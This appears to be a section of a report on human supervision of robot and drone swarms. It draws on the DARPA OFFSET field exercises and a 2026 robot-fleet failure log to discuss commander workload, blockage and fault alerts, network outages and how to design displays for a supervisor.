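Drone 23's position is wrong by an unknown and growing amount, and Drone 77 may be falsifying its position. Marking either with an ordinary dot on the map could send the supervisor or a ground team to the wrong side of the valley. The map should instead show positions measured by neighbouring drones. If no such measurements exist, it should show the last position another drone confirmed, with a circle that widens as the information gets older.

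## Field exercises and working fleets

A supervisor's screen can show out-of-date positions for the whole swarm at once. At an army training site in Tennessee in November 2021, a radio network fault left one commander with robot positions at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander told Adams and colleagues afterwards. Field exercises include the weather, radio trouble and breakdowns that laboratory studies leave out, but nobody can repeat the same day with a different display, so it is hard to tell what helped.

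The exercise was the last in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) lists six field experiments since 2017, with increasingly difficult objectives. Two companies, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each led a team. The teams' swarms searched a mock town of about 45 buildings for printed tags that stood for hostile people, explosives and other targets.

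Some tags had radio beacons that could take a robot out of the exercise. A drone then flew back to the launch area, and a ground robot drove to a "medic" if the swarm had found one. These robots were not faulty, but the commander still had to notice that they had stopped working on the mission.

### The commander's workload

The Raytheon team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the town as a model on a table, and could not see the real swarm. Two people took turns in the role. Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload in 12 shifts, using a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, neural networks converted the last 30 seconds of readings into scores for different kinds of effort. The researchers combined these scores into a total on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

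Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in overload. The published figure of 3.2 per cent comes from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

These estimates are rough. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft for visual workload. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. If the commanders' visual workload peaked when their other workload did, the true peaks were higher than the estimates. But stress raises the heart rate, which seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The true share of time in overload could therefore be above or below three per cent.

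Swarm size explains little of the variation between shifts. The largest share of overload, 9.5 per cent, came on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated robots. In the next session, with the same number of simulated robots, the share was zero. It was also zero in a shift when the team had 140 real and 50 simulated robots, although two commanders shared that shift and only one wore the sensors.

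The often-quoted figure of 100 robots calls for caution for the same reason. On 16 November, when DARPA's guests came to watch, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes. The total of 103 for the later part of the shift included simulated robots. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained supervisor would probably find the work harder.

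The commanders' activities at peak workload are more useful to a designer than the average workload. The highest estimate of the whole exercise, 70, came seven minutes into the shift on 16 November, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked above the launch area and whether the drones flying home had finished their tasks or been knocked out. About half an hour later, the commander spent more than three and a half minutes in overload while working out how many robots were still active, knocked out or in need of new batteries. Finding out which robots were out of action was among the hardest parts of the job, even with an interface built for supervising a swarm.

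Launching a prepared plan took little effort because the commander only had to press a button, but choosing individual robots took much more. One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to pick robots for a task. In one early shift, the software assigned both real and simulated robots, so the commander had to select simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area.

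Faulty robots would create the same work if the software kept assigning tasks to them. The software should therefore stop assigning tasks to a drone as soon as it flags the drone as suspect, even if it does not alert the supervisor.

### What the commander could see

Pointing at a robot brought up an icon showing its type, equipment, battery level and current task, and whether its data were up to date. A summary that stayed in view gave the number of available drones and ground robots. When the game knocked a robot out, its picture changed, a notice appeared and the commander heard a sound. A synthetic voice announced failed tasks, for example "Surveil failed".

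In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the exercise, Adams said the icons let the commander quickly see if something was wrong with a vehicle. She added that leaving out unnecessary information helped keep the workload down. This is plausible, but the team did not run comparable shifts without them, so the exercise can't show how much the icons helped.

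The peaks in workload suggest a weakness in the display. Each icon shows the state of one robot, but the commander wanted to know how many robots were out of action and why. A line such as "41 drones returning: 25 knocked out, 12 finished, four low on battery" would have shown this at a glance. In the hiker search, the same kind of line could separate drones returning for a routine battery change from those with a fault.

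When both teams flew together, the Raytheon team's display also showed the other team's robots, but with less information. It showed each robot's battery as either full or empty, apparently because the real level was missing. A supervisor who saw a false empty reading could easily think a drone was about to fall. The display should leave a missing value blank or mark it as unknown.

Live video was of limited use at the Raytheon team's earlier exercises because the pictures were poor, the network had little spare capacity and robots often lost contact. The camera view in the proposed display for the hiker search might therefore be unavailable when the supervisor asks for it. A stored photograph that the drone has already sent would be more dependable.

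### Hundreds of short blockages

A drone is blocked when it cannot find a clear path, usually because other drones are in the way. It then hovers and plans again. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, examined the first hour of the shift on 16 November, when the team had 81 drones in the launch area. They found 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, and 195 of those ended within 30 seconds. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute.

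If every blockage had raised an alert, the commander would have received an average of at least 40 every ten minutes, four times the threshold for an alarm flood in a process plant. Waiting 30 seconds before raising an alert would have removed about four-fifths of them, and waiting a minute nearly all. But hovering drones use power, and these drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so each minute of waiting used five to ten per cent of the flight time.

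Some blockages may have ended only because the commander stepped in. A "nudge" command made a drone climb before it planned a new path, and the commander could also stop a drone or send it home. Commanders normally gave the drones time to clear blockages themselves, but this one intervened early with guests watching. Brown and Adams do not separate the blockages that cleared by themselves from those that the commander cleared, so it remains uncertain how long a system should wait before raising an alert.

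In Brown and Adams's simulations before the exercise, drones that started two metres apart instead of five had the fewest blockages but spent the most time blocked. A drone stuck in a bad jam counts once, while one in lighter traffic may get free and then be blocked again by another obstacle. A graph of new alerts could therefore show the fewest alerts when congestion was worst. Brown and Adams recommend looking at total blocked time as well as the number of blockages, and a supervisor's display could show both.

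They also ran the plan for 16 November through a simulator 20 times. The simulated blockages rose and fell at much the same times as the real ones, with a correlation of 0.82. A team could use such a forecast to warn the supervisor that dozens of drones will briefly get in each other's way at launch. The software could then alert the supervisor only to blockages that are worse or last longer than forecast.

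### Wind and lost radio links

On 17 November, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, stronger than any the Raytheon team had flown in. The radio network also failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every robot and the program that relayed the commander's orders. The supervisor's longest overload of the exercise came during this period, when the real swarm had done nothing except a test flight with two drones.

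At 13:31 the commander launched the plan, but the display received no data from the robots. Almost at once, drones of one model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall out of the sky. The commander could not give new orders until the data returned about four minutes later, and then tried to send every Solo home. Other team members had been asking for this while the data was missing, so people elsewhere on the site apparently knew more than the display showed.

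Adams and colleagues think the wind most likely tilted the Solos beyond a set limit, after which they stopped correcting themselves. A badly configured pressure sensor or a hardware failure could also explain it. Whatever the cause, the failed drones were all Solos, and knowing that was more useful to the commander than a diagnosis of any one drone. Software that compared failures by model could have sent a single alert with a command to recall all the Solos. This would still have needed a working radio link, so the crew also needs a way to reach the supervisor by voice.

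The next day, the commanders lost contact with all their robots because of a fault in one part of the network. A system that treated every missing heartbeat as a failed robot would have reported that the whole swarm had failed. Single robots also lost contact regularly because buildings and trees blocked their line of sight to the base station. If a drone is behind a building, the software should wait until the drone is overdue before alerting the supervisor. If the whole swarm loses contact within seconds, the supervisor needs one alert about the network.

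Many drones also failed together in the accidents at Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney, but published accidents probably make shared failures look more common than they are. When hundreds of drones fall into a harbour, there is an official report, while a dead motor on a single drone is usually recorded in an unpublished repair log.

### Failed robots and the people who fetched them

Neither OFFSET team published a count of the robots that failed. The Raytheon team had 183 robots, but the number of broken ones cannot be worked out from the number in use. The number of active robots fell steeply at times on 16 November, largely because of casualties in the game. Seventeen of the 91 robots in the launch area did not deploy in the first 35 minutes, and Adams and colleagues do not explain why.

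*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) is a similar account by the Northrop Grumman team. The team brought 274 robots and by the end had 174 working at once, all of them real. The paper reports occasional collisions and on-site repairs but gives no numbers for either. Both accounts describe systems their writers had built, and neither gives enough data to calculate a failure rate.

Most failed tasks in the Northrop Grumman swarm happened because a robot could not locate itself accurately or find its way. These robots were more like the drifting drone in the hiker search than the one that lost a motor. When a robot failed, others had to take over its task or the commander had to change the plan. The ground robots were generally too imprecise to enter buildings, which kept the team mostly to the first phase of the mission. An outlier detector would not have flagged this problem,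 because the ground robots shared it.

One operator gave the 174 robots their orders, but at least 11 other people supported them. A commander decided what the swarm should do. A "swarm health engineer" monitored the radio network and the condition of individual robots, and tried to diagnose and fix problems remotely. A field officer led eight or nine people who set out, recovered and repaired robots. Including the operator, the team had one person for about every 14 robots. The team had settled on these roles over several exercises, based on how much work one person could handle.

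Dividing the work this way avoids sending every alert to the supervisor. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate a robot but did not have to watch for faults while directing the search. In the hiker search, a technician could receive the repair list and most alerts about broken drones, and the supervisor would receive only those that affect the search. If the team is too small for a separate technician, the software has to do more of the work of sorting alerts.

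The Raytheon team describes no such engineer in its account of the exercise, but its commander also depended on people outside, who changed batteries and watched for danger. To revive drones that the game had knocked out, someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device, and this was safe only after many of the drones had landed. Repairs in a real search might have to wait for the same reason. A display could help by showing the ground crew when the launch area will next be clear, instead of alerting them each time a drone comes down.

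Adams says one person can supervise so many robots largely because the robots recover by themselves. In her example, a drone with a low battery calls for a replacement and flies home, and another drone takes over its task without any action from the commander. Someone still has to change the battery.

### A fleet that restarts its own robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, includes a failure log, which the OFFSET accounts lack. Ninety-six two-armed robots packed phones into boxes while a shared control program learned from their successes and failures. Each robot worked at its own station and did not coordinate its movements with the others, so they were a fleet rather than a swarm. The log can therefore show how often robots fail and how they return to work, but not how a broken robot affects neighbours that rely on it.

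In nearly seven hours of work, 22 of the robots had 30 faults between them:

| Cause | Faults | Robots affected | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer or network | 19 | 18 | 15 min |
| Hardware, such as a joint, battery or sensor | 9 | 6 | 8 min |
| Robot not ready, such as switched off | 2 | – | – |

The robots operated for a total of 660 hours, with one fault every 22 robot-hours. This is between the eight hours that Bjerknes and Winfield used and the 100 hours in the earlier example with 500 robots. At the fleet's rate, 500 robots would have about 23 faults an hour, nearly twice the 12 alerts an hour that a supervisor might manage, even with no false alarms. These robots have arms and do complicated work, so drones could have a quite different rate, but the comparison suggests that 100 hours may be optimistic.

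Merging faults would have helped, because some hit several robots at once. When the researchers combined faults that began within two minutes of each other, the 30 faults formed 19 groups, or one every 22 minutes, which is a comfortable rate for one person.

Usually, nobody had to order a restart. At 11:24, robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base. The recovery software restarted it at the same station in 11 minutes while the rest of the fleet carried on, and the robot was working again at 11:37.

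The software replaces a failed robot's control program with a new one and rebuilds its connections. It also discards any movement instruction meant for the old program, because the robot may have moved since. If a control program stops responding, the software shuts it down immediately, without first checking whether it has crashed or is only slow. A mistaken shutdown loses at most one attempt at packing a phone, typically about three minutes of work. Acting on weak evidence makes sense when so little work is at stake, but it would be reckless to shut down the flight controller of a drone in the air on the same basis.

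This repair happened without a supervisor's decision, but operators were still needed. The software could not fix hardware, and a robot could resume only after an operator had reset its workstation. Operators also watched for danger and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

The fleet lost 8.3 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3 per cent of its time. The researchers compared output in the ten minutes before and after 14 of the fault groups. The fleet typically completed 99 per cent as many attempts afterwards, and never fewer than 88 per cent. The researchers also used the log to calculate the effect of restarting the whole fleet after each group of faults, as network failures had required at Fort Campbell. With ten-minute restarts, the fleet would have completed only 74 per cent as many attempts. Although the restart figure is only a calculation, it allows a comparison between two ways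 of handling the same day's faults, which was not possible in the OFFSET exercises.

Automatic recovery did not always work. Robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of each other, around 17:17, after a computer memory problem, and had not returned when the run ended more than an hour later. Three other faults were unresolved at the end. The software can restart a robot's control program any number of times, so a robot could in principle keep failing and restarting without anyone deciding that it needed repair. A sensible rule would alert a person when a robot has not returned within, say, 15 minutes, or when the same robot fails again. Robots 44 to 47 would then have produced one alert between them. Alerts for repeat failures would have caught some of the nine hardware faults, since these occurred on only six robots.

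The 1.3 per cent figure covers only the time robots lost to these faults, not how well they worked the rest of the time. Robots 6 and 7 failed at most of their packing attempts, while robots 3 and 4 succeeded at most of theirs. The researchers do not explain the difference, which could come from the robots, their workstations or how operators judged the results. All four robots would pass a check on whether the control program is responding, so a supervisor would have to see how often each robot succeeded to find the two that needed attention.
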